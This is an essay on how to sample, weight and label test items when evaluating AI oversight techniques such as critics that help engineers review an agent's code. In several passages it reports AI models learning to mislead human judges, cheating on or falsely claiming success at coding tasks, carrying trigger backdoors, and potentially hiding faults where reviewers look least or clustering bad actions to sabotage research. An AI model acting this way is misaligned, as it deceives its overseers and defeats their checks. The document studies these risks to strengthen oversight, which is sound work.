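An evaluator can choose to measure performance on all cases that arise in deployment, or only on those the judge would get wrong without help. If unaided judges usually do well, a representative sample of all deployment cases will be mostly easy ones, and a technique can score well on it while failing every hard case.

In this invented example, unaided judges reach the correct verdict on 950 of 1,000 outputs and the wrong one on 50.

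| Procedure | Right on the 950 easier outputs | Right on the 50 harder outputs | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Technique A | 950 | 5 | 95.5% |
| Technique B | 945 | 40 | 98.5% |
| Coin flip | 475 | 25 | 50.0% |

Technique A almost never helps judges when they need it, yet its overall accuracy is only three points below Technique B's. A random sample of 200 outputs would contain about ten of the harder outputs, too few to measure how well either technique works on them.

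If evaluators test only on the harder outputs, any technique that changes verdicts will look useful, because unaided judges get all of these outputs wrong by definition. Even a coin flip gets half of them right. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how many correct verdicts a technique turns into wrong ones.

Luck can also create a false group of hard cases. Suppose all the items are equally difficult and judges make random mistakes on 10% of them. If an evaluator collects the items that one judge missed and shows them to a second, equally good judge, the second will get about 90% right without any technique. It is safer to define the harder group as the items that most judges of the specified kind would get wrong unaided, and to identify these items using judges who do not take part in the comparison.

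Records of real use probably contain too few hard cases to test oversight well. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the analysis found scientists use AI most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they call hardest. If people avoid giving a model tasks they expect it to fail, a log of their requests will underrepresent those tasks. People may start sending such tasks once they trust the model more, or once an oversight technique gives them a reason to.

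Signs of doubt in a log, such as follow-up requests, may help an evaluator find difficult work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that scientists using ChatGPT asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request demanded more expertise. But follow-ups miss the errors that matter most for oversight, which are the ones that raised no doubt.

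The target cases depend on the claim. A company estimating how many wrong verdicts it will get next month needs a sample from all its traffic. Testing whether a technique extends oversight beyond what people can do alone requires cases where people alone fail. One study can do both if it draws extra hard cases and then weights them back to their true share.

### Training against a judge changes the items

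Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model for approval changes its outputs so that the errors left are mainly the ones reviewers miss. Gigerenzer's overconfidence experiments did not have this problem, because the cities the students were asked about did not change in response to the students' judgments.

The effect can occur without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 80 are obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 76 in all. Suppose training then removes every error that reviewers caught. The new model makes 24 errors, 8 obvious and 16 subtle. If reviewers are still as good at catching each kind, they will catch about 10 of the 24, or 43%. The 76% catch rate measured on the old model's errors would be far too high for the new model, even though the model has improved and the reviewers are no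 worse.

In practice, training may not reduce the number of errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that were small even then. The models either answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers trained one model to score well under a reward model based on human judgments of such arguments, and another to score well under a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot had shown that human reviewers mostly wrote simple tests.

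They then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program. The judges didn't know which model had produced an output. After training, correctness hardly changed, but approval rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Rise in approval of wrong outputs (points) |
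|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 |

For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model had got wrong both before and after training. Judges approved many more of the wrong outputs produced after training. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write less readable programs with fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The short time limits surely made the judges easier to mislead, and rewarding code for passing two easy tests encourages this behaviour. The experiment shows that an evaluator can keep the questions fixed and still end up with a different population of items, though it does not measure how large the effect is in today's models.

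Deliberately planted errors may be poor substitutes for the ones that training produces. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. The detector did no better than chance on misleading outputs that came from ordinary training.

The items should come from the model that people will deploy, after its training has finished. If developers use the oversight technique as a training signal, the outputs must come from a model trained against that technique. Each new round of training or new judge requires new outputs.

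The requests people make also change over time. In a study of Claude Code over seven months, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people increasingly asked the agent to deploy and run code, analyse data and write documents. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of its Economic Index that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, its chat product, fell from 24% of traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. Models also influence what people ask. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of participants' own ChatGPT conversations, found that conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the model quadrupled over the study period, and that the trend was stronger after the release of GPT-4o.

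An evaluator who updates the requests and the outputs at the same time cannot tell which change affected the result. One remedy is to run every new model on a fixed set of requests, which isolates the effect of training, and to draw a second, current set to estimate performance in deployment.

### Logs and task sets to draw from

A sampling frame is the list or log from which evaluators draw their items. A company testing a technique for its own use can start from its own logs. Other evaluators depend on published studies of AI use, public chat logs and collections of occupational tasks. Balayn et al. (2026) call the published evidence on AI use fragmented, because reports often cover different questions and use different methods.

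Company studies of AI use mostly supply the proportions of different kinds of use. Anthropic's analysis tool, formerly Clio and now Anthropic Insights, has Claude read a sample of conversations, answer set questions about each, and group the open-ended answers into clusters. Outside researchers see descriptions and counts of the clusters but never the conversations. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use restricted access in a similar way. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, AI models classified over a million conversations, and researchers' queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. An evaluator could use such a study to decide what share of a test set should be legal questions, but would have to find the questions elsewhere.

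These studies hide some cases that matter for oversight. Clio drops topics that too few people raise, to protect individuals, but this could also remove a rare and dangerous kind of request. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) records that the company withheld or edited clusters that described how users got around its safeguards. These clusters covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, depending on the study. The samples also excluded business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who used the models through the API, the interface for other software, so they would contain few of the cases needed to evaluate code review inside companies.

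An evaluator also cannot safely estimate an error rate from these studies. According to the same appendix, if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The answers can't show how often things go wrong unless the question explicitly offers a "nothing notable" option.

Outsiders can read the items in public logs, but the people in those logs chose to take part. WildChat, one of the best known, holds about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who consented in return for free use (*ShareChat*, 2025). The three outside groups tested their questions on WildChat before applying them to Claude data. Because WildChat contains more casual and creative use, some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. An oversight technique tuned on WildChat could mislead its developers in the same way.

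Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* introduces a more specialized open log, which includes researchers' clicks as well as their queries. The AI Observatory has pooled seven datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. One of the project's leaders told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that no independent source exists to corroborate the companies' own reports. The pooled data provide a partial check on those reports, but they exclude people who never agree to share their conversations.

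The sizes below, including one from the trade site PPC Land, are large by the standards of psychology, but they do not fill the gaps in coverage.

| Frame | Size and period | Coverage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, March 2026 | 1 million conversations, 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API | PPC Land |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | Continuous daily sampling | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
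| Outside studies of Claude | About 250,000 conversations each, April–May 2026 | Free, Pro and Max users; for Claude Code, only those who opted in | Anthropic |
| Scientists' use of ChatGPT | Over 500,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | One plan for academic researchers | Liao and colleagues |
| WildChat | About 1 million conversations | People who accepted free access | *ShareChat* |
| Ai2's science tools | Over 250,000 queries, February–August 2025 | Researchers using those tools | Ai2 |

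Occupational task sets start from the work people do instead of the requests they send to an AI. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval, for which experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Such a set can include work that people do not yet give to AI, which usage logs miss. But a list of tasks does not show how often each one comes up, and weighting by employment gives a very different mix from weighting by traffic. People in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 user survey, close to those occupations' share of Claude use, but they make up 4% of US employment. Traffic is the better guide to what a reviewer of AI work will see this year. Employment might be a better guide if AI use spreads evenly through the economy, but it is uncertain whether that will happen.

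Logs and task sets are a better source of requests than of suitable outputs, so the evaluator still has to run the deployed model on those requests, with the tools and context it would have in real use.

### Cases that have not happened yet

Some tasks that oversight techniques are meant for have never occurred, so no log contains them. For example, a laboratory may expect to have AI agents judge whether the next model is safe to deploy, using research that no person could check unaided.

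The laboratory can specify much of this in advance. It knows what form the output will take, such as a research report with code and data, and what decision depends on it. It can choose the judges, their training, their time and the help they get. It can require that the agent knows much more than the judge, that no answer key exists, and that training has rewarded the agent for winning approval. An evaluator can try to reproduce all these conditions with existing tasks.

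The laboratory cannot specify what mistakes the future agent will make, how often it will make them, or which outward signs will go with them. A tidy report may indicate sound work today but stop indicating it after another year of training. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make some mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also think some arguments may rely on concepts people cannot follow.

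Error rates on ordinary tasks are a poor basis for extrapolation. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Developers would not have found those rates in a log of tasks that a model can do.

Two kinds of stand-in with known answers have been proposed for cases beyond human ability. The first is a form of sandwiching in which experts mark what non-experts judge. This reproduces the knowledge gap between agent and judge. The second is research that people finished after the model's training data ended, so the agent cannot simply recall the result. In both, though, a human worked out the answer, so neither includes an argument that nobody can follow.

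Hoffrage and Hertwig mention that when a population is unclear, researchers can instead build a small artificial world and control everything in it. For oversight, this could be an invented codebase in which the evaluator knows every fault. The evaluator can use it to test whether a technique can work under stated conditions, but not to estimate how common the faults will be in practice, because the evaluator chose them.

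The claim should cover only the part of the population that the items represent, with bounds given for the rest. If a technique is 90% accurate on familiar cases, and 20% of future cases will be unfamiliar, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% to 72% + 20% = 92%. Only an argument that the unfamiliar cases resemble some tested ones can narrow that range, and the 20% is itself a guess.

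### A worked example: reviewing an agent's code changes

A coding agent submits changes to a company's software. Engineers review the changes with help from an AI critic, which comments on possible faults, and the company wants to know how well this review process works. It first describes the population as "code changes written by AI", which covers everything from student exercises to the agent's edits to a payment system.

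In eight weeks of the company's records (all the numbers here are invented), the agent submitted 12,000 changes. Software merged 3,000 of these automatically, mostly formatting, and engineers reviewed the other 9,000. The company leaves out the automatic merges because no judge sees them. If engineers with the critic are right on 92% of the changes they review, and every automatic merge was harmless, including the merges would raise the figure to 94%. The company notes the exclusion in case the agent learns to make a risky change look like formatting.

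In a pilot, engineers without the critic review a random sample of the 9,000 changes, and specialists then audit the same changes at length. About 4% of the sampled changes are ones that most engineers get wrong, which implies roughly 360 such changes in the full set. A simple random sample of 300 changes would contain only about 12 of them. The company sets two targets, one for all reviewed changes and one for those that most unaided engineers get wrong.

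The company also plans to replace the agent in January with a version it has trained to win the critic's approval. Testing the critic on the old agent's changes would make it look better than it is, because the old agent never learned what the critic overlooks. The company therefore keeps the logged requests but has the new agent carry them out again in a copy of the codebase.

The unit takes longer to settle. Engineers approve one change at a time, so a single change is the natural choice. But an agent could spread a fault over several changes, each of which looks harmless alone. The company keeps the single change as its main unit and plans a separate, smaller test on completed tasks with all their changes. The resulting statement for the main test reads:

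> The population is all code changes that version 2 of the agent submits for human review in the company's repositories from 4 January to 28 February 2027, including weekends, whether an employee or another agent requested them. Each change counts once, as first submitted, together with its description and test results. Changes that software merges without human review do not count. The judge is the engineer on review duty, who did not request the change, has up to 15 minutes, and sees comments from version 3 of the critic. A verdict is wrong if the engineer approves a change with a fault that the company would want fixed before release, or rejects a change without one. Target 1 is all changes in this population, in the proportions in which they occur. Target 2 is the changes on which most such engineers would reach the wrong verdict without the critic. The result no longer applies if the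 company retrains the agent, replaces the critic or changes the rules of review.

The population consists of future requests, but the requests in the test come from the past eight weeks. The company is assuming that the two periods are alike, which it can check in March by comparing the size, purpose and location of the changes. A new project that moves the agent from web pages to the payment system would break the assumption. So would letting engineers approve changes from their phones, because that would change the judge even if the agent and the critic stayed the same.

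## Drawing and weighting the items

After defining the population, evaluators have to pick cases from it, and benchmark developers seldom do this at random. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 with a language model, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. The experts then recorded how each benchmark's developers had chosen the items. Many developers had combined several methods.

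| Method | What developers did | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Mapped out the kinds of task and picked items to cover them | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Kept the items in a larger set that met stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Took a dataset that was easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | Drew items by chance from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% | 7.0% |

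These shares are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Targeted selection is sometimes appropriate, and Simonsohn recommends choosing stimuli deliberately when the aim is to test an explanation. But of the four methods, only random selection gives each case a known chance of being selected, and evaluators need those chances to estimate a population rate from a test score. In 42.6% of the benchmarks, developers also reused items from earlier benchmarks and so inherited other people's choices.

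An experiment at OpenAI shows how much the choice of items can matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and had an unreleased model write the next reply to each. They compared this with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had previously provoked misbehaviour. They used both tests to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. When the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%, which is close to chance. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because Challenging Prompts don't exist for other categories. It also measures how models behave, not how well judges catch misbehaviour.

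Even with random sampling, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were about as accurate overall as assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation reproduced the model's working environment imperfectly.

### Simple random, stratified and cluster samples

In a simple random sample, every case in the sampling frame has the same chance of selection. The evaluator numbers the cases, selects a sample with a random number generator, and records the generator's starting value so that others can repeat the draw. Williams and colleagues sampled individual messages, which gives long conversations more weight.

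In a stratified sample, the evaluator sorts the cases into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. Suppose the company from the previous section sorts its 9,000 reviewed code changes by the files they touch, and gets 7,200 routine changes (80%), 1,620 changes to code that several products share (18%), and 180 changes to payment and login code (2%). A simple random sample of 300 would typically contain about six payment and login changes, but could by bad luck contain only one or two. Stratifying lets the company choose how many of these changes to include. The company can't stratify by whether a change is faulty, because it won't know that until specialists have audited the change.

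**Cluster sampling** means drawing whole groups and testing several items from each. The company might pick 20 of the agent's tasks and test 15 changes from each, which saves setting up 300 separate copies of the codebase. But changes from one task tend to resemble each other, so the fifteenth adds less information than the first. If each cluster supplies m items and the correlation between results in the same cluster is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

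design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 15 changes per task and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 3.8, so the 300 changes are equivalent to about 79 independent ones. Taking three changes from each of 100 tasks reduces the design effect to 1.4 and raises the equivalent number to about 214.

Cluster sampling can also overrepresent changes from small tasks. If every task has the same chance of selection and supplies 15 changes, selecting a task with 15 changes brings in all of them, while selecting one with 150 brings in only a tenth. The company can correct this by making each task's chance of selection proportional to the number of changes it contains.

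### Weighting the code-review sample

Evaluators often want more of a rare kind of case than a proportional sample would supply. They can oversample it, then give each item a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. If yᵢ is 1 when the judge's verdict on item i is right and 0 when it is wrong, and πᵢ is the item's chance of selection, the estimated accuracy for the population is

Â = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/πᵢ

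Suppose the company draws 100 changes from each stratum. A routine change then stands for 72 changes in the log, a change to shared code for 16.2, and a payment or login change for 1.8. These are the results:

| Stratum | Share of changes | Weight per item | Right verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 72 | 95 |
| Shared code | 18% | 16.2 | 80 |
| Payment and login | 2% | 1.8 | 60 |

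The weighted accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.18 × 80% + 0.02 × 60%, or 91.6%. The plain average over the 300 items is 78.3%.

The 91.6% is an estimate of how often engineers will reach the right verdict on the changes they actually review. The 78.3% would be their accuracy if the three kinds of change were equally common, which they aren't. It could be useful for comparing two versions of the critic if the company has decided in advance to care equally about the three kinds, but it shouldn't be reported as the accuracy of code review.

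The company should report the 60% accuracy on payment and login changes separately because it barely affects the overall figure. If engineers misjudged every one of these changes, overall accuracy would fall only from 91.6% to 90.4%. Yet these changes, a fiftieth of the total, already account for 72 of the 756 wrong verdicts expected in eight weeks, or nearly a tenth. An agent trying to get a fault past its reviewers would have reason to put it there. The company should also count the faults that engineers missed separately from the sound changes that they rejected, since the two mistakes have very different consequences.

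How to divide the 300 items depends on which estimate matters most. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the overall estimate is most precise when each stratum's share of the items is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the results within it. The standard errors below assume the accuracies in the example.

| Design | Routine / shared / payment and login | Standard error, all changes | Standard error, payment and login |
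|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 240 / 54 / 6 | 1.6 points | about 20 points |
| Proportional strata | 240 / 54 / 6 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Neyman's allocation | 204 / 84 / 12 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Equal strata | 100 / 100 / 100 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

With equal samples from each stratum, the company loses less than half a point of precision overall, and its estimate for payment and login changes is about four times as precise as with proportional samples. Neyman's allocation gives the best overall estimate but samples too few payment and login changes for the company to learn much about them.

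A common measure of what unequal weights cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

With equal weights, the effective sample size equals the number of items. Here it is 9,000² / 544,968, or about 149, which is half of the actual sample. The formula understates the sample's precision in this case because it ignores that verdicts vary least on the heavily weighted routine changes. The standard error of 1.9 points is what a simple random sample of about 216 would give. The effective sample size is more useful as a quick warning, especially when a few items carry very large weights. For example, if the company tests half of the changes that the critic flags and only one in a hundred of the others, each unflagged change in the sample stands for 100, and a single wrong verdict on one of them moves the overall estimate by more than a percentage point.

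**Post-stratification** applies weights after the draw. If a simple random sample contains 4% payment and login changes instead of 2%, the company can weight the accuracy in each of the three strata by its true share. The same method can predict performance on a new mix. If a payments project raises that stratum to 10% of changes and routine work drops to 72%, expected accuracy is 88.8%. An outside evaluator could similarly weight legal, coding and other questions from a public chat log by the shares a company has published. The last two calculations assume that accuracy within each stratum stays the same, which is doubtful if the new payment changes are harder than the old ones or if the public log contains easier legal questions.

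Weighting cannot make up for cases that had no chance of selection. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Reweighting the remaining conversations would not show how the model behaves with attached files. The same problem arises when evaluators drop items that experts could not label.

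### What changes when bad cases are rare

Many test sets for monitors contain equal numbers of good and bad cases. Suppose a monitor raises an alert on 90% of bad cases (its hit rate) and on 10% of good ones (its false-alarm rate). Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, also depends on the base rate b:

precision = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b))

| Bad cases | Alerts per 10,000 cases | Correct alerts | Precision |
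|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,008 | 9 | 0.9% |

The monitor's accuracy is 90% in every row, and its AUROC is also the same. But at a base rate of 1%, someone has to check 12 alerts on average to find one bad case. A company that can investigate 100 alerts a week could use a monitor with the first row's precision, but would soon start ignoring one with the third row's.

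To get back to 90% precision when one case in a hundred is bad, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% instead of 10%. A balanced test with 100 good cases can't establish a rate that low, because a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would still have a 37% chance of raising no false alarms.

Balanced test sets are still an efficient way to measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Neither depends on the base rate, as long as the good and bad cases in the test resemble those in deployment, so an evaluator can measure both on a balanced set and then calculate precision for any base rate. The calculation is less reliable for human judges, who may become more willing to approve when almost everything they see is fine. If they do, the evaluator has to test them at close to the real base rate.

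### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

If a technique's true failure rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, of about 3/n. After 300 items without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 items without a failure. If each item is a code change that takes a specialist an hour to audit, that is roughly 17 years of full-time work.

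The required sample size grows just as quickly for a monitor that must catch rare bad cases. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of them requires testing it on about 300 bad cases with no misses. If 1% of all cases are bad, a simple random sample would need about 30,000 cases to include those 300.

A clean result is much weaker evidence when the failure rates being compared are very low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. If none of the 520 answers is harmful, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. One harmful answer among the 520 would then be slightly stronger evidence than none, shifting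 the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

All of this assumes independent items drawn from the target population. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results that AI developers have reported, and shows why a published zero may not meet this assumption. One result came from repeated runs of the same task, and another from challenge tasks with 30 attempts at each. Putting either count into the 3/n formula would give a meaningless bound. A reported "0%" with no denominator may not mean there were no failures, since 0.4% also rounds to zero.

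Sampling more traffic helps only up to a point. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million conversations.

The 3/n bound also requires evaluators to know which failure they are counting. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The method builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 1,000 reviewed changes revealed 12 kinds of fault that engineers miss, and four of those kinds appeared only once, the estimated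 chance of a new kind in the next change is 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

Li and colleagues turn this into an upper bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough. They also extend the method to items whose distribution differs from that in deployment. However, the bound depends on what counts as a new kind of fault, so a developer who labels every fault a "logic error" will soon stop finding new kinds.

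#### Extrapolating from the worst items in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a different source of information, the probability that a given query produces the behaviour, called its elicitation probability, p. A model that refuses a dangerous request on one try may comply on another, so a query can have a measurable p even if nobody has yet seen it cause harm. The method forecasts the highest p of any query in a much larger deployment.

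1. Draw queries at random and estimate p for each, either by sampling many responses or by reading off the probability the model gives to a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

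Suppose the fitted line gives p = 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. Extending the line gives about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution. They tested the method on Claude models that are now old, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. In their main misuse test, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, and 34% were too low, compared with 72% too low for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. But the Gumbel forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on the logarithmic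 scale, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off.

The method needs the test queries and the deployment queries to come from the same distribution, which is a serious restriction because users adapt to a model and attackers adapt faster. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimates how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources, found that its estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. The ten highest scores must also lie far enough into the tail for the line to be straight, and a fit to ten points varies with which queries happen to be sampled. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, far smaller than the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

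Estimating small values of p ordinarily takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) need fewer because they sample responses from an unsafe model, which often produces harmful ones, and reweight them to match the model under test. This is the same idea as oversampling payment and login changes. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful response. Each estimate covers only one query, so an evaluator still needs a sample of queries.

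For an oversight technique, p could be the chance that an AI judge approves a particular faulty item, which an evaluator can measure by running the judge many times. Measuring p for a human judge would be much harder, because one person can't give a hundred independent verdicts on the same code change.

### Sampling for averages and searching for the worst case

Whether a rare failure matters depends on how much damage one failure can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) takes this into account. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In this sketch, an AI agent trained by debate does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends out a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Debate training is supposed to keep the agent's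 share of wrong outputs below some bound ε.

That bound is enough only in a low-stakes setting, which Buhl and colleagues define as one where the largest loss from any single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared with everything at stake. They have no reliable way to tell which errors the judges will miss, so they assume that every error causes the maximum possible harm. The argument then depends on how many bad actions the agent needs to sabotage the research.

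Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them, about ten, are bad. If sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, the agent will almost certainly fail. If one is enough and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the run is above 99.99%. Even an error rate of one in 10,000, which took 30,000 clean items to establish, leaves about a 10% chance of at least one bad action per run.

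An average can mislead in the low-stakes case too. A 1% error rate across 100 runs could mean that every action was bad in one run and none were bad in the other 99. The evaluator therefore has to show that errors do not cluster, and an agent that coordinates its actions might cluster them on purpose.

A representative sample is enough when harms accumulate gradually, as with hours wasted on rejected code or small errors that later work corrects. Where one approval could release a dangerous model or hand over control of a data centre, evaluators should look for the cases most likely to defeat the technique. They can hire people to attack it, run an algorithm that optimizes items against the judge, or train a model to get bad work approved. Retraining after a mistake doesn't help if the first mistake is catastrophic, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails in high-stakes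 settings.

A successful search proves that a failure is possible but not that it will ever happen in use. An unsuccessful search may only mean that the searchers looked in the wrong place or their algorithm got stuck. Jones and colleagues discuss both problems. Kaur adds that the value of a failed attack depends on how well the attack separates safe systems from unsafe ones. If an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a harm rate of one in 1,000. A failure provides no evidence if the attack succeeds equally often against both. To use this result, evaluators would have to try their attacks on systems that they know to be unsafe and that resemble the one under test.

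Evaluators of an important oversight technique will usually need both a random sample of items and a search for items on which the technique fails, and they should report the two results separately. If judges are right on 92% of 500 random items and 20% of 100 items that attackers devised, the combined accuracy of 80% doesn't estimate accuracy on any population of items, and it would fall if the attackers worked harder.

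### Items chosen for their difficulty

Some recent methods choose items to suit the model being tested. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow from adaptive school exams, which give harder questions to students who are doing well. Their statistical model gives each language model an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

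P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

After each answer, the procedure re-estimates θ and picks the unused item with the largest value of a²P(1 − P). For a given discrimination a, this value is largest when P is one half, because an item that a model will almost certainly pass or fail provides little information about its ability. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the method used a fiftieth of the items and predicted how models would rank on a related benchmark better than random selection did.

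Raw averages can't be compared across models under this procedure, because a weak model gets easy items and a strong one gets hard items, and both may answer about half correctly. Hofmann and colleagues therefore report θ instead of accuracy. θ works well for ranking models, but a value such as 1.3 does not give the rate of correct verdicts.

Removing items that are too easy or too hard has a similar effect. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tests nine reference models 40 times on each item and keeps the item if at least one model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. This invented example applies such a filter to judges' verdicts on 1,000 cases.

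| Cases | Judges right without help | Judges right with a new technique | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | 98% | 98% | no |
| 200 intermediate | 50% | 50% | yes |
| 100 misleading | 5% | 45% | no |
| All 1,000 | 79.1% | 83.1% | |

On the filtered set, accuracy is 50% with and without the technique, so an evaluator would conclude that the technique does nothing. The filter removed the misleading cases because nearly every judge gets them wrong, but these are the cases oversight techniques are supposed to help with.

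Evaluators can sometimes recover a population rate from an adaptive test. They estimate the judge's θ from the chosen items, use the formula to predict P for every item in a separate random sample from the population, and average the predictions. This requires a model that fits the judge's behaviour and a known difficulty for every item in the random sample. To estimate those difficulties, someone must already have marked other judges' answers to the same items, which requires knowing the correct answers.

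## Getting correct answers without keeping only the checkable items

The code review estimates in the previous section assume that specialists can settle every change they audit. Suppose they can settle only 75 of the 100 payment and login changes, and that engineers were right on 57 of those 75. An evaluator who drops the other 25 will report 76% accuracy. The true accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 57%, if the engineers were wrong on all 25, to 82%, if they were right on all 25. The specialists probably gave up on the most complicated changes, which engineers with 15 minutes are also likely to misjudge, so 76% is probably too high.

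### How far selection can shift a score

Let y be 1 when the judge's verdict on an item is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let π be the probability that someone labels the item, meaning that they establish its correct answer. In a large sample, average success among the labelled items is E[πy] / E[π]. Since E[πy] equals E[π]E[y] + Cov(y, π),

success among labelled items − true success = Cov(y, π) / E[π]

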